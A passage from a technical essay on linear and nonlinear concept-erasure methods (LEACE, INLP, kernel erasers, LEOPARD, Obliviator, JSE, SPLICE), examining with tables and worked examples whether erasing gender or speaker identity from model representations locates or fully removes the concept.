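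The eraser x − (v·x)δ also combines a measure, v, with a direction of change, δ, but the similarity is only structural. The directions of Park and colleagues come from pairs that differ only in the concept, and their theory covers only the final layer. The eraser's δ comes from averages over biographies of women and men who also differ in their jobs and much else. In both cases, the direction of change does not determine the measure without a further assumption. Their construction also suggests that the missing information might come from how the model uses its vectors to choose words, which fitting an eraser does not take into account.

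Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point for representations in general in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we rewrite every vector x as Tx, where T is an invertible matrix, the difference between the group means, δ, becomes Tδ, but the weights of a score, v, must become (T⁻¹)ᵀv to keep every score the same. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning weights into directions stays consistent under all such changes, except the useless rule that sends everything to zero.

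An orthogonal eraser relies on this kind of conversion because it uses δ itself as the weights. Changing the coordinates will generally change the scores it assigns to people, even though the vectors contain the same information. LEACE's scores stay the same because Σ changes along with the coordinates, so Σ⁻¹δ transforms as weights should.

How much this matters depends on where in the network the vectors come from. Yao and colleagues note that inside an attention head, one can transform the query vectors and compensate in the key vectors without changing what the model computes, so the angles between queries are arbitrary. This transformation doesn't change the main stream of vectors between layers, so it gives no reason to distrust the angles there.

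### Removing more than necessary

The eraser has so far moved vectors along one direction, but an orthogonal projection that removes δ and any other directions also makes the group means equal. Every subspace that contains δ, including the whole space, therefore passes the test of erasure. At best, the several hundred directions that INLP removed from BERT span one of infinitely many such subspaces.

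*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) argues against treating the number of directions INLP removes as a property of the concept, for example by concluding that a concept needing 300 rounds is more complicated than one needing 20. An invertible change of coordinates preserves the information and all the linear scores but can change the count. In the two-dimensional example, INLP needed two rounds because the least-squares probe did not point along δ. If we whiten the data first, the probe points along the difference between the means, and one round is enough. The paper objects only to treating the count as the concept's dimension, not to the other findings of studies that report a count.

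*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such counts for several networks and tasks, removing directions until no newly trained linear probe could beat chance. In one case, 23 directions had to be removed for a parity target (whether a number is odd or even), although one is in principle enough for a target with two values. In fine-tuned language models with 768 channels, probes had fallen to chance in only 4 of 16 cases when the limit on removed directions was reached. The count is a useful sign of how redundantly a network holds the information, but it doesn't show where the information is.

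### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues measured redundancy directly, using BERT's representations of the biographies, which cover 28 professions and 2 genders. Besides retention and leakage, they report *purity*, the error rate of a probe for the other concept inside the subspace, and *interference*, the corresponding error rate outside it. Good isolation means high purity and low interference.

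The table below gives all results as accuracies in per cent, so purity and interference are 100 minus the figures in the last two columns. For comparison, a probe on the whole representation predicted gender with 99.1% accuracy and profession with 74.7%. Always guessing the most common label gave 53.5% for gender and 30.0% for profession.

| Subspace and method | Own concept, inside (retention) | Own concept, outside (leakage) | Other concept, inside | Other concept, outside |
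|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 30.0 | 74.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 30.0 | 73.5 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 86.5 | 99.2 |
| Profession, discriminant analysis | 76.0 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 99.2 |
| Profession, orthogonal projection | 72.0 | 30.0 | 99.2 | 84.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 73.4 | 84.9 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of redundancy. A logistic probe's score, which is one number per biography, predicts gender as well as the entire vector does. But discarding that number barely reduces accuracy. A new probe on the remainder is still right 98.7% of the time, so the information was also present outside the first probe's direction. Naowarat and colleagues warn that studies of how concepts are arranged in a representation have usually chosen subspaces for high retention, so the studies' conclusions may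 not hold for other subspaces that retain the concept equally well.

They also take the equal retention of logistic regression and LEACE as a sign that the two methods found different gender subspaces. This is weaker evidence than the leakage, because LEACE's score has the weights of a least-squares probe. Both figures of 99.3% therefore come from fitted probes and may measure nearly the same thing. The score that an orthogonal projection uses, with weights parallel to δ, is a better comparison, and it reached 99.1%.

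The last three rows show the effects of the direction and the score separately. Discriminant analysis is a linear classifier that finds the directions in which the groups differ most relative to the spread within them. Its scores span the same space as LEACE's, but it removes different directions. The orthogonal projection removes the same directions as LEACE but uses different scores. LEACE agrees with discriminant analysis in the columns for the inside of the subspace, and with the orthogonal projection to within 0.1 points in the columns for the outside. An experimenter who examines only what is left after erasure sees only the "outside" columns and could barely distinguish LEACE from the orthogonal projection, even though gender is almost perfectly predictable from the part one of them removes and much less so from the part the other removes.

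The gap can be just as large for a concept with two values. When Naowarat and colleagues used versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the orthogonal score predicted gender with 72.9% accuracy and LEACE's score with 95.9%. Leakage was nearly equal, at 67.8% and 68.5% respectively.

### Why isolation runs in one direction only

By these measures, the gender subspace looks well separated from profession. Erasing it with LEACE lowered profession-prediction accuracy only from 74.7% to 73.5%, and the removed part alone was no use for predicting professions. Erasing profession with LEACE lowered gender-prediction accuracy from 99.1% to 84.9%.

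The asymmetry comes mostly from the difference in size between the two subspaces. The gender subspace is a single line, so its purity is high almost automatically. Interference is also likely to be low, because removing one dimension out of 768 seldom hurts the prediction of a concept that many directions can predict. The profession subspace can have up to 27 dimensions, so it can easily include directions that also predict gender. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that the two LEACE subspaces overlap, and that the measures failed to detect the overlap from the gender side because the gender subspace is so small. A claim that gender "is isolated from" profession therefore does not imply that profession is isolated from gender.

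Low interference does not prove that two concepts occupy different parts of the representation, because information about a concept can be redundant. The profession subspace found by logistic regression predicts gender with 86.5% accuracy, which is poor purity, but removing it does not make gender prediction less accurate. Gender information was present both inside and outside that subspace.

### How far the extra conditions narrow the candidates

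Someone who defends identification can accept all this and ask for more than successful erasure. Three conditions together do a lot of narrowing.

An orthogonal projection leaves little leakage only if the subspace it removes contains δ, or very nearly does. Choosing the smallest subspace that is sufficient then excludes all other directions, including the surplus ones INLP removes. Ravfogel and colleagues already advise this for R-LACE. The smallest sufficient dimension is the rank of the covariance matrix between representations and labels, which is one for gender. Unlike the number of directions INLP removes, it does not depend on the coordinates.

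High retention constrains the score. The share of the variance in gender that a score explains, p(1 − p)/(vᵀΣv), is largest when vᵀΣv is smallest. If Σ has an inverse, exactly one v with v·δ = 1 achieves this:

v = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

LEACE's v gives the most informative score. Choosing that score rules out a + 9b, and also rules out the orthogonal score unless it happens to be the same. LEACE was designed to minimise the mean squared change, which for centred data equals ‖δ‖²·vᵀΣv, so the smallest edit also uses the most informative score. I think the best available answer to the objection is that these two reasonable demands lead to the same eraser, though each has its limits.

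In practice, accuracy is a coarse way to compare scores. On the original BERT, the orthogonal score and LEACE's differed by 0.2 percentage points in predicting gender, too little to prefer one based on retention. On the fine-tuned versions, the difference was 23 points, which is enough to choose between them.

The selected eraser also depends on the dataset as much as on the model, because δ and Σ summarise a particular collection of biographies. If the collection had included more female surgeons, both would have been different, and so would the "location" of gender, without any change to BERT. Minimality and retention single out this eraser. The success of the erasure contributes little to the choice, because with two labels one can calculate δ and Σ without erasing anything, and the erasure is then bound to succeed on the same data.

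The most informative score may also not be the right one. SPLICE gives up some retention by design to keep occupational cues out of its measure of gender. Park and colleagues give an example in which high retention would be misleading. If the French texts in a dataset were disproportionately about men, a gender probe could learn to use a text's language as evidence of gender. Its accuracy on that dataset would rise, but its direction would partly represent French.

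## Whether the concept is gone: nonlinear predictors and new data

Even a carefully chosen linear eraser shows only that linear predictors fail without the part it removed. Nonlinear predictors may still succeed. Suppose that after erasure, one coordinate x of people's vectors is 0 for every woman, −2 for half of the men and 2 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so gender is linearly guarded. But x² is 0 for women and 4 for men, so squaring x reveals everyone's gender.

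Anyone who claims that a concept is gone therefore has to say which predictors failed to recover it. They also have to say which data the predictors failed on, because an eraser fitted to some biographies may leave gender recoverable from others.

### The kernel experiments of 2022

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* erased gender from nonlinear features of the vectors to try to stop nonlinear predictors from recovering it. A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two lists of such features without computing the lists, which can be long, or even infinite for the Gaussian (RBF) kernel. The game between eraser and predictor in R-LACE depends only on the dot products of the vectors, so Ravfogel and colleagues could replace those dot products with kernels.

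Their procedure has three steps:

1. Approximate the kernel's features with a list of 1,024 numbers per word.
2. Play the R-LACE game on these lists and project out one direction.
3. Train a small neural network to turn each original word vector into an edited word vector whose features resemble the projected ones. This step is necessary because users want word vectors, and the projection produces feature lists.

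They then trained new predictors, called adversaries, to recover gender from the edited vectors. These were GloVe vectors of male-biased and female-biased words. Before the edit, predictors using any of the kernels could identify gender from them with over 99% accuracy. If the paper's hypothesis of one right kernel was correct, at least one of the erasers should have prevented every nonlinear adversary from recovering gender.

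The table gives the average accuracy of three kinds of adversary, in per cent. A random guess would get about 50.

| Kernel used to erase | Adversary with the same kernel and settings | Same kernel family, other settings | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 97 |
| Gaussian (RBF) | 69 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| Linear | 54 | 54 | 97 |

The protection was partial against an adversary identical to the one in the game, and it varied widely (the standard deviations for the three nonlinear kernels were 11 to 16 percentage points). It mostly disappeared against other nonlinear adversaries. Changing only the settings of the polynomial kernel raised accuracy from 59% to 98%. A neural network with a single hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel was used for erasure, and mixtures of kernels protected no better than single ones. The linear eraser protected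 against the network as well as the nonlinear erasers did.

An adversary with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% against every eraser. Someone who tested the edited vectors only with that adversary would have concluded that gender was gone, but a small network could still recover it almost perfectly.

### What the failure does to the identification argument

The polynomial and Gaussian erasers each succeeded in a different feature space, but after either edit the network could still predict gender about as well as before. Treating successful erasure as identification would mean that each eraser had identified gender, when at best it had found something that one kind of predictor relied on. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that they found no single feature space that encodes gender exhaustively, and they call exhaustive erasure an open problem.

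This is less of a problem for the linear version of the argument, because the theorem on linear guardedness covers all linear predictors. The kernel experiments had no such theorem for all nonlinear predictors, and success against one predictor did not carry over to others. The experiments also don't rule out a suitable kernel, because they covered a limited set of kernels and one kind of word vector. Some of the leakage may have come from the network in the third step, which only approximates the intended edit.

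The failure can also be expected in principle. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against linear adversaries in that space. In the opening example, with x and x² as the features, the group means are (0, 0) for women and (0, 4) for men, so the eraser deletes the second feature and keeps the first. No linear predictor can then use (x, 0) to predict gender, but a new adversary can still predict it by squaring x.

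An eraser meant to stop every adversary has to work in the opposite order, editing the vector first so that any features an adversary computes afterwards have the same average in both groups. Matching the averages of the Gaussian kernel's features is enough, because if two groups have the same average feature list under that kernel, their distributions are identical and no predictor can tell them apart. The condition is still equal group means, as in the theorem on linear guardedness, but in a much larger space.

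### Why this matters to a linear classifier

Someone who plans to use a linear profession classifier might reply that nonlinear adversaries are irrelevant. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell addressed this case in *Log-linear Guardedness and Its Implications* (2023). A log-linear classifier computes a linear score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities (logistic regression is the two-class version). A concept is log-linearly guarded when no such classifier can predict it from the vectors better than a constant guess. If gender is guarded in this way, whether someone who sees only the predicted *profession* could still work out the person's gender depends on how many professions there are.

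With two professions, the prediction depends only on whether one linear score is above a threshold. Someone guessing gender from the predicted profession can either guess the same gender for everyone or guess "woman" for one profession and "man" for the other. The second strategy is itself a linear rule for predicting gender, so if no linear rule beats a constant guess, it doesn't either.

In the opening example, suppose the classifier assigns one profession to everyone with x above −1 and another to everyone else. The first group contains all the women and half of the men, in equal numbers. Guessing "woman" for the first group and "man" for the second is right for two thirds of the people, the same share as guessing "man" for everyone.

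With three professions the protection can fail completely. Suppose their scores are −x, 1 and x, and the classifier predicts the profession with the highest score. It predicts the first profession at x = −2, the second at x = 0 and the third at x = 2. Every woman is predicted to have the second profession and no man is, so the prediction reveals gender exactly. Someone guessing gender can group the first and third professions together, even though no single threshold on x separates the people in them from everyone else. A classifier for 28 professions allows many more groupings. Whether a real classifier leaks gender in this way depends on where training happens to put its boundaries.

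The protection in the two-class case also requires that no linear *rule* beats a constant guess, and equal group means don't guarantee that, as the six-person example in the first section showed. The protection also limits only how well someone can guess gender. The classifier with its threshold at −1 still gives the first profession to every woman and to only half of the men.

### Three nonlinear erasers

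Methods from 2025 and 2026 edit the vectors first and then compare the groups, training the eraser to reduce a measure of how much the edited vectors depend on the concept. One measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the distance between the groups' average feature lists. Another, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), sums the squared covariances between features of the vectors and features of the labels. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, each measure is zero only if the vectors and the concept are statistically independent. A value of exactly zero on the whole population would therefore guarantee that no predictor could recover the concept from the edited vectors. Training only brings the measure close to zero on a sample, which is a weaker result.

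**LEOPARD**, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), is the most conservative of the three. It keeps the orthogonal projection of the linear methods but chooses it to minimise the MMD between the projected groups. The user decides how many dimensions to keep. In the version that worked best on gender, a linear eraser based on LEACE first equalises the group means, and LEOPARD then searches for a projection within the remaining dimensions.

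Before any edit, a neural network could predict gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0% accuracy from BERT's representations of the biographies. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the same gender, and profession accuracy fell to 65.5%. With only 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. Two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, left gender more predictable and profession less predictable than LEOPARD did with 150 dimensions. Gender and profession accuracy were 58.8% and 55.6% after FaRM, and 56.4% and 51.4% after KRaM.

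Removing one direction was enough to stop linear predictors from detecting gender, but stopping a neural network required removing more than 600. A subspace that large contains much besides gender, which makes it hard to locate gender by erasing it. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that strong erasure with a projection often means removing a large subspace, and they plan to try nonlinear erasers for this reason.

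**Obliviator** replaces the projection with a series of neural networks. In each round, Akbari and colleagues train a network to lower the HSIC between its output and gender, while trying to keep the output strongly dependent on the original vector, the vector from the previous round and, in the "supervised" version, the profession label. A second step selects features of the output that are related to the information worth keeping but have no covariance with gender, and the next round starts from those features. Akbari and colleagues use several rounds because removing gender competes with keeping the other information, and they expect a single round to produce a poor compromise.

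Every round gives a usable set of vectors, so they could also track how much profession accuracy fell with each further reduction in gender accuracy. The accuracy of their neural-network probes eventually fell to about that of a constant guess, whereas with the best earlier methods it had stopped 8 to 14 percentage points higher across three datasets. The loss in profession accuracy varied with the model, and was small for the supervised version on vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Akbari and colleagues infer that this loss reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world.

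**The conditional autoencoder** of *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) preserves information more simply. An encoder network turns the vector X into a code T of 512 numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds X from T and the gender label Z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between T and Z. Because the decoder receives Z directly, T only needs to contain the information in X other than gender.

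The paper formalizes this intuition as a guarantee. I(X; T) is the information that the code carries about the vector, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the vector that remains once gender is known.

1. T is computed from X. If it is also independent of Z, then I(X; T) = I(X; T | Z), so knowing gender doesn't change how much the code reveals about the vector.
2. By the definition of conditional information, I(X; T | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | T, Z).
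3. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly from T and Z, the last term is zero, and I(X; T) = H(X | Z).

Because uncertainty can't be negative, no code that is independent of gender can carry more information about X than that. An eraser with perfect reconstruction and perfect independence therefore removes all information about gender and keeps as much information about X as such a code can.

The guarantee describes an ideal that training may not reach. The proof also assumes that the vector is a combination of gender and some other factor statistically independent of gender. If the other information is correlated with gender, an eraser cannot hide gender completely and keep all of that information. In the paper's simulation with a four-valued concept, the code lost more of the one coordinate correlated with the concept as that correlation gradually increased. A neural network's accuracy in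 predicting the concept from the code stayed at chance throughout.

The paper also criticises how Obliviator preserves information. HSIC is a good test for the absence of dependence, but a high value doesn't mean that a lot of information has survived. Multiplying all the edited vectors by a tiny number preserves their information but pushes their HSIC with the original vectors towards zero under a fixed Gaussian kernel.

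The table below shows results for the three erasers on BERT's representations of the biographies. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the others from the October 2026 paper. The two papers used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
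| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The autoencoder's advantage is large, and it needs no profession labels. It also outperformed Obliviator on vectors from three other language models, although on LLaMA the two were compared at a point where gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy, well above a constant guess. One reason for caution is that the paper reports the run with the best trade-off out of five for each configuration, though it does this for every method.

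### How close to gone

The October 2026 paper tests its own eraser in more ways than most, using several kinds of probe. Its main probe has five hidden layers, and the paper warns that the smaller networks common in earlier work can miss leakage and so make erasure look better than it is. On a set of tweets labelled by dialect as a proxy for race, where a constant guess gets 50.1%, a four-layer network reached 52.9%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3% on the same codes, so here too, relying on one probe would have been misleading.

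The paper therefore adds a test that doesn't use a classifier. It computes the HSIC between codes and labels on held-out tweets, then shuffles the labels 500 times to see how large the value gets by chance. Samples of 1,000 tweets were always enough to detect dependence in the unedited vectors, but at that size the test never detected it in the codes in 20 attempts. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in the codes in 13 of 20 attempts, and in 10 of 20 on a second dataset. At the 5% level the paper used, chance alone would produce about one detection in 20. So the codes still depended on race, but so weakly that detecting it took thousands of tweets.

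What the adversary knows also matters, because some edits are reversible and anyone who learns the formula can undo them. The paper tried this on an edit called MiMiC, which shifts and rescales vectors so that one group's mean and covariance match another's. MiMiC was applied to a language model's internal states to make toxic prompts look non-toxic. New probes identified the toxic prompts with 71.3% accuracy from the edited states, 84.9% after the edit was reversed, and 86.8% from untouched states. A projection is safer in this respect because it maps many different vectors to the same point.

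These nonlinear methods have made the claim of erasure much stronger than it was in 2022, but they have added little support for the claim of identification. A linear eraser removes a direction that one can examine, whereas the conditional autoencoder rewrites the whole vector as a new code, leaving no separate removed part that could show where gender was encoded.

### Leakage on new data

The claims so far about predictors assume that the test data are new. LEACE makes the group means equal on the data used to fit it, so a linear probe fitted to the same data has no information it can use to predict the concept. Because the algebra guarantees this result, it is not evidence that the concept is gone from the model's representations in general.

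The difficulty on new data comes from estimating the group means. Let d be the difference between the average woman and the average man in the fitting sample, and δ the difference in the whole population. The eraser's matrix A satisfies Ad = 0, so in the population

Aδ = A(δ − d).

The remaining difference is the estimation error after the eraser has acted on it. More data reduce this error, but even a small difference can help a probe if it lies in a direction in which the vectors otherwise vary little.

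Naowarat and colleagues note that earlier studies of erasure, including the one that introduced LEACE, often fitted the eraser and trained the probe on the same data. Their own leakage figures come from separate data, where the guarantee doesn't hold, which is why gender could remain partly predictable from BERT's vectors after LEACE, especially in the fine-tuned versions. Erasing *profession* from the fine-tuned versions also left some leakage, with probes reaching 38.0%, against 30.0% for a constant guess.

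The problem is much worse when new data contain new classes. Naowarat and colleagues studied HuBERT, a model that turns short slices of recorded speech into vectors of 768 numbers, and tried to erase the speaker's identity. They fitted LEACE to recordings of 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on 40 other people. To check for damage, they also measured how well a probe could recognise phones, the individual speech sounds.

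On the unedited vectors, a probe identified which of 40 speakers was talking with 79.9% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for always guessing the same speaker. After LEACE, it still reached 54.4%. Fitting LEACE to the probe's own training data instead reduced accuracy to exactly 2.7%, so an experimenter who ran only this second test would have reported perfect erasure.

Fitting the eraser to more people helped, and so did removing more dimensions:

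| Speakers used to fit LEACE | Dimensions removed | Speaker accuracy afterwards (%) | Phone accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 54.4 | 87.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 39.7 | 87.6 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 23.8 | 87.4 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 11.3 | 86.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 6.9 | 82.9 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 3.7 | 63.4 |

With 40 dimensions removed, going from 40 to 1,172 speakers lowered accuracy by only about 15 points. Removing 300 dimensions hid much more speaker information and barely affected phone recognition. But bringing speaker accuracy close to that of a constant guess required removing 700 of the 768 dimensions, which lowered phone accuracy by 24 points. These figures all come from linear probes, so a nonlinear adversary might recover more.

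Speaker identity is harder to erase than gender because the list of possible speakers is endless. The eraser equalises the average vectors of the speakers in its sample, but a new speaker's voice can differ from theirs in directions that the eraser didn't learn from the sample. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and with the world's languages. A fixed list of classes doesn't remove the problem entirely, though. The 39 phones were the same in all three datasets, and after LEACE erased them, a probe still recognised them with 29.6% accuracy, against 7.8% for a constant guess.

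In the speech experiment, LEACE passed the erasure test perfectly on the 40 speakers it was fitted on. But the subspace it found captured the differences between those 40 people, and much of what distinguishes other speakers lay outside it. So erasure can identify a subspace that fits the labels used without identifying the whole concept they are meant to stand for.

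## Whether only the concept is gone: correlated attributes

An eraser can also remove too much, including information that merely accompanies the concept in the data. If most of the nurses in a collection of biographies are women and most of the surgeons are men, the average vector for women's biographies differs from the average for men's partly because the biographies describe different jobs. A linear eraser has to remove the whole difference between the averages, including the part that comes from the jobs.

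### Splitting the erased direction in two

He and colleagues give a formula for how much of the erased direction comes from each source. Take a dataset with only nurses and surgeons. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let W be 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. (In this section W always means this task label, not LEACE's whitening matrix.) The other symbols are:

- q, the share of people who are nurses;
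- μ₁ and μ₀, the mean vectors of the nurses and of the surgeons;
- ρ₁ and ρ₀, the share of women among the nurses and among the surgeons;
- c₁ and c₀, the covariance between the vectors and gender among the nurses alone and among the surgeons alone.

By the law of total covariance, the covariance of X and Z is the average covariance within professions plus the covariance between the professions' averages of X and Z.

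1. The average within the professions is (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁.
2. For the other part, a person's profession predicts the mean vector μ₀ + W(μ₁ − μ₀) and the share of women ρ₀ + W(ρ₁ − ρ₀). Both are linear in W, and W has variance q(1 − q), so their covariance is q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

Adding the two gives

Σ_XZ = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

The last term depends only on how nurses differ from surgeons, so it would be there even if women and men in the same profession had identical vectors.

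Suppose half of the people are nurses and half are surgeons, and women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons, so q = 0.5 and ρ₁ − ρ₀ = 0.6. Suppose also that the professions' mean vectors differ by (0, 4), and that the covariance with gender within each profession is (0.1, 0). The task adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × (0, 4) = (0, 0.6), so the total covariance with gender is (0.1, 0.6). The direction the eraser removes to erase gender is therefore within 10 degrees of the direction that separates nurses from surgeons.

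Removing this direction by orthogonal projection leaves a single line. The table shows the four groups' positions on that line, with the surgeons' mean at zero.

| Group | Share of people | Mean vector before | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 40% | (0.125, 4) | −0.53 |
| Men nurses | 10% | (−0.5, 4) | −1.15 |
| Women surgeons | 10% | (0.5, 0) | 0.49 |
| Men surgeons | 40% | (−0.125, 0) | −0.12 |

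Women and men now have the same average, −0.33, so gender is linearly guarded. But the edit mostly removed profession. The distance between the average nurse and the average surgeon fell from 4 to 0.66, while the distance between women and men in the same profession hardly changed, from 0.625 to 0.616. The averages for women and men match only because two differences cancel. Women are further up the line than men in the same profession, but most women are nurses, and nurses are further down the line than surgeons.

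### When a probe picks the direction

Erasers that take their direction from a probe, as INLP does, can mix up two attributes even when the attributes are unrelated in the dataset as a whole. Consider four people whose first coordinate encodes gender and whose second encodes profession: a woman nurse at (1, 1), a woman surgeon at (3, −1), a man surgeon at (−1, −1) and a man nurse at (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates women from men perfectly, but many training methods favour the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. The first coordinate alone gives a margin of 1, while the direction (1, 1) gives about 1.41, because the two people nearest the first boundary also differ in profession. A gender probe trained this way will therefore use profession too, although this makes it no more accurate.

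INLP then projects out (1, 1), which turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). Before the edit, a profession classifier that used only the second coordinate gave both nurses a score of 1 and both surgeons −1. After the edit, it gives the woman nurse 0 and the man nurse 2, so its scores now depend on gender.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a general version of this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume the easiest conditions for the probe, in which the concept and the task occupy separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates alone predict it with 100% accuracy. The best probe that uses only the concept's coordinates has a few examples nearest its boundary. If the task's coordinates can also separate these examples by concept, a maximum-margin probe will give the task's coordinates some weight. The proof tilts the concept-only probe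 slightly towards the task's coordinates. This widens the margin for the nearest examples, and the others are far enough from the boundary to stay outside the margin. The first INLP projection then mixes the two attributes, and later projections can't undo the mixing. If INLP runs for long enough, it can reduce every vector to zero.

Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that didn't rely on the concept, which they obtained by training on examples with only one value of the concept. Erasing the concept should not change such a classifier's decisions. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the task was to detect whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as *nobody* and *never*. They varied how often the contradiction and negation labels agreed in the data they gave to INLP. At 50% agreement the labels are unrelated.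 At every higher level they tried, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. With 80% agreement between the two, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started.

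The classifiers behind these figures stayed fixed while the vectors changed, and retraining them could recover some of the loss. The theorem also applies less widely than the paper's title suggests. LEACE removes the difference between group means. Among the four people above, the average woman and the average man differ only in the first coordinate, so LEACE would leave the profession coordinate unchanged. It avoids this mistake but not the one in the covariance formula, which arises when the labels themselves are associated.

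Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with adversarial removal, which trains a network to do the task while preventing a concept classifier from succeeding. They measured the network's reliance on the concept by comparing its accuracy on the minority examples, where the usual association fails, with the accuracy of a classifier known not to use the concept. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced the reliance but left a substantial amount. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. The concept classifier's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate at which the task and concept labels agreed. Its accuracy would be the same after perfect removal, because the task alone predicts the concept that well, so we can't tell from it whether the removal worked.

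### Estimating both subspaces together

One response is to tell the eraser about the task. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, look for a concept subspace and a task subspace at the same time, and assume that the two are perpendicular. Their method, JSE, works as follows:

1. Fit two logistic regressions together, one for the concept and one for the task, with perpendicular weights.
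2. Check the task direction. It must predict the task better than a constant guess does, and it must predict the task better than it predicts the concept. If it passes, set it aside by projecting it out, and fit both regressions again.
3. When no further task direction passes, apply the corresponding checks to the concept direction found in what is left. If it passes, add it to the concept subspace.
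4. Remove the concept subspace found so far from the original vectors, bring back the task directions, and repeat from the start until no new concept direction passes.
5. Project out the concept subspace and train a new task classifier.

INLP has only the first kind of check, so it will remove a direction that is more informative about the task than about the concept. JSE compares the two predictions to try to prevent this.

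Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which, for each value of the concept, 90% of examples had the matching task label. They then tested them on data in which the concept and the label were not associated. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the concept was whether the background was water or land. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the task was to classify hair colour and the concept was sex. In MultiNLI, the concept was whether the second sentence ended in two exclamation marks. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the combination of task label and concept value on which the classifier was least accurate.

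| Eraser | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| R-LACE | 57.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| JSE | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

On Waterbirds, LEACE and R-LACE did more harm than good. The accuracies for each combination of bird and background suggest why. Without erasure, the classifier was right on 98% and 92% of the two common combinations, and on 77% and 73% of the two rare ones. After LEACE, it was right on only 61% and 79% of the common combinations but on 91% and 95% of the rare ones, so its dependence on the background had reversed. The nurses and surgeons show the same pattern. After erasure, women nurses and men surgeons, the common groups, are only 0.41 apart on the line, while men nurses and women surgeons, the rare groups, are 1.64 apart.

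JSE achieves its results by giving up the guarantee of equal group means, so a linear probe can still predict the concept, at least through the task. It also depends on its assumption about the angle between the concept and task directions. When Holstege and colleagues set that angle to 75 degrees in artificial data, JSE removed a little of the task and left a little of the concept, though it still did better than the other erasers. It did worse than LEACE on MultiNLI, where they suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in BERT's vectors.

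### Keeping the task's covariance

SPLICE, which its developers later renamed SPLINCE, keeps the guarantee as well as the covariance with the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters construct it in four steps:

1. Whiten the vectors.
2. Find the whitened directions that covary with the concept. The map has to send these to zero.
3. Choose the space in which the results will lie. It must include the directions that covary with the task, together with every direction perpendicular to both the concept's and the task's. Move each vector into this space along the concept directions.
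4. Undo the whitening.

No such map exists if the concept and the task covary with the same direction, since the map would have to both delete and preserve that direction. If their directions are perpendicular after whitening, LEACE already preserves the task's covariance and the two methods give the same result.

For the nurses and surgeons, the map has to send (0.1, 0.6) to zero and leave (0, 1) unchanged, which gives (a, b) → (0, b − 6a). This puts the average nurse and the average surgeon 4 apart again, as they were before any edit. It does so only by rescaling, since b − 6a is the position on the line in the table multiplied by about −6. The gap between women and men in the same profession therefore grows too, to 3.75. The change of scale may help a layer that is already trained, but not a newly trained linear classifier.

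### Why erasing gender overall leaves it within professions

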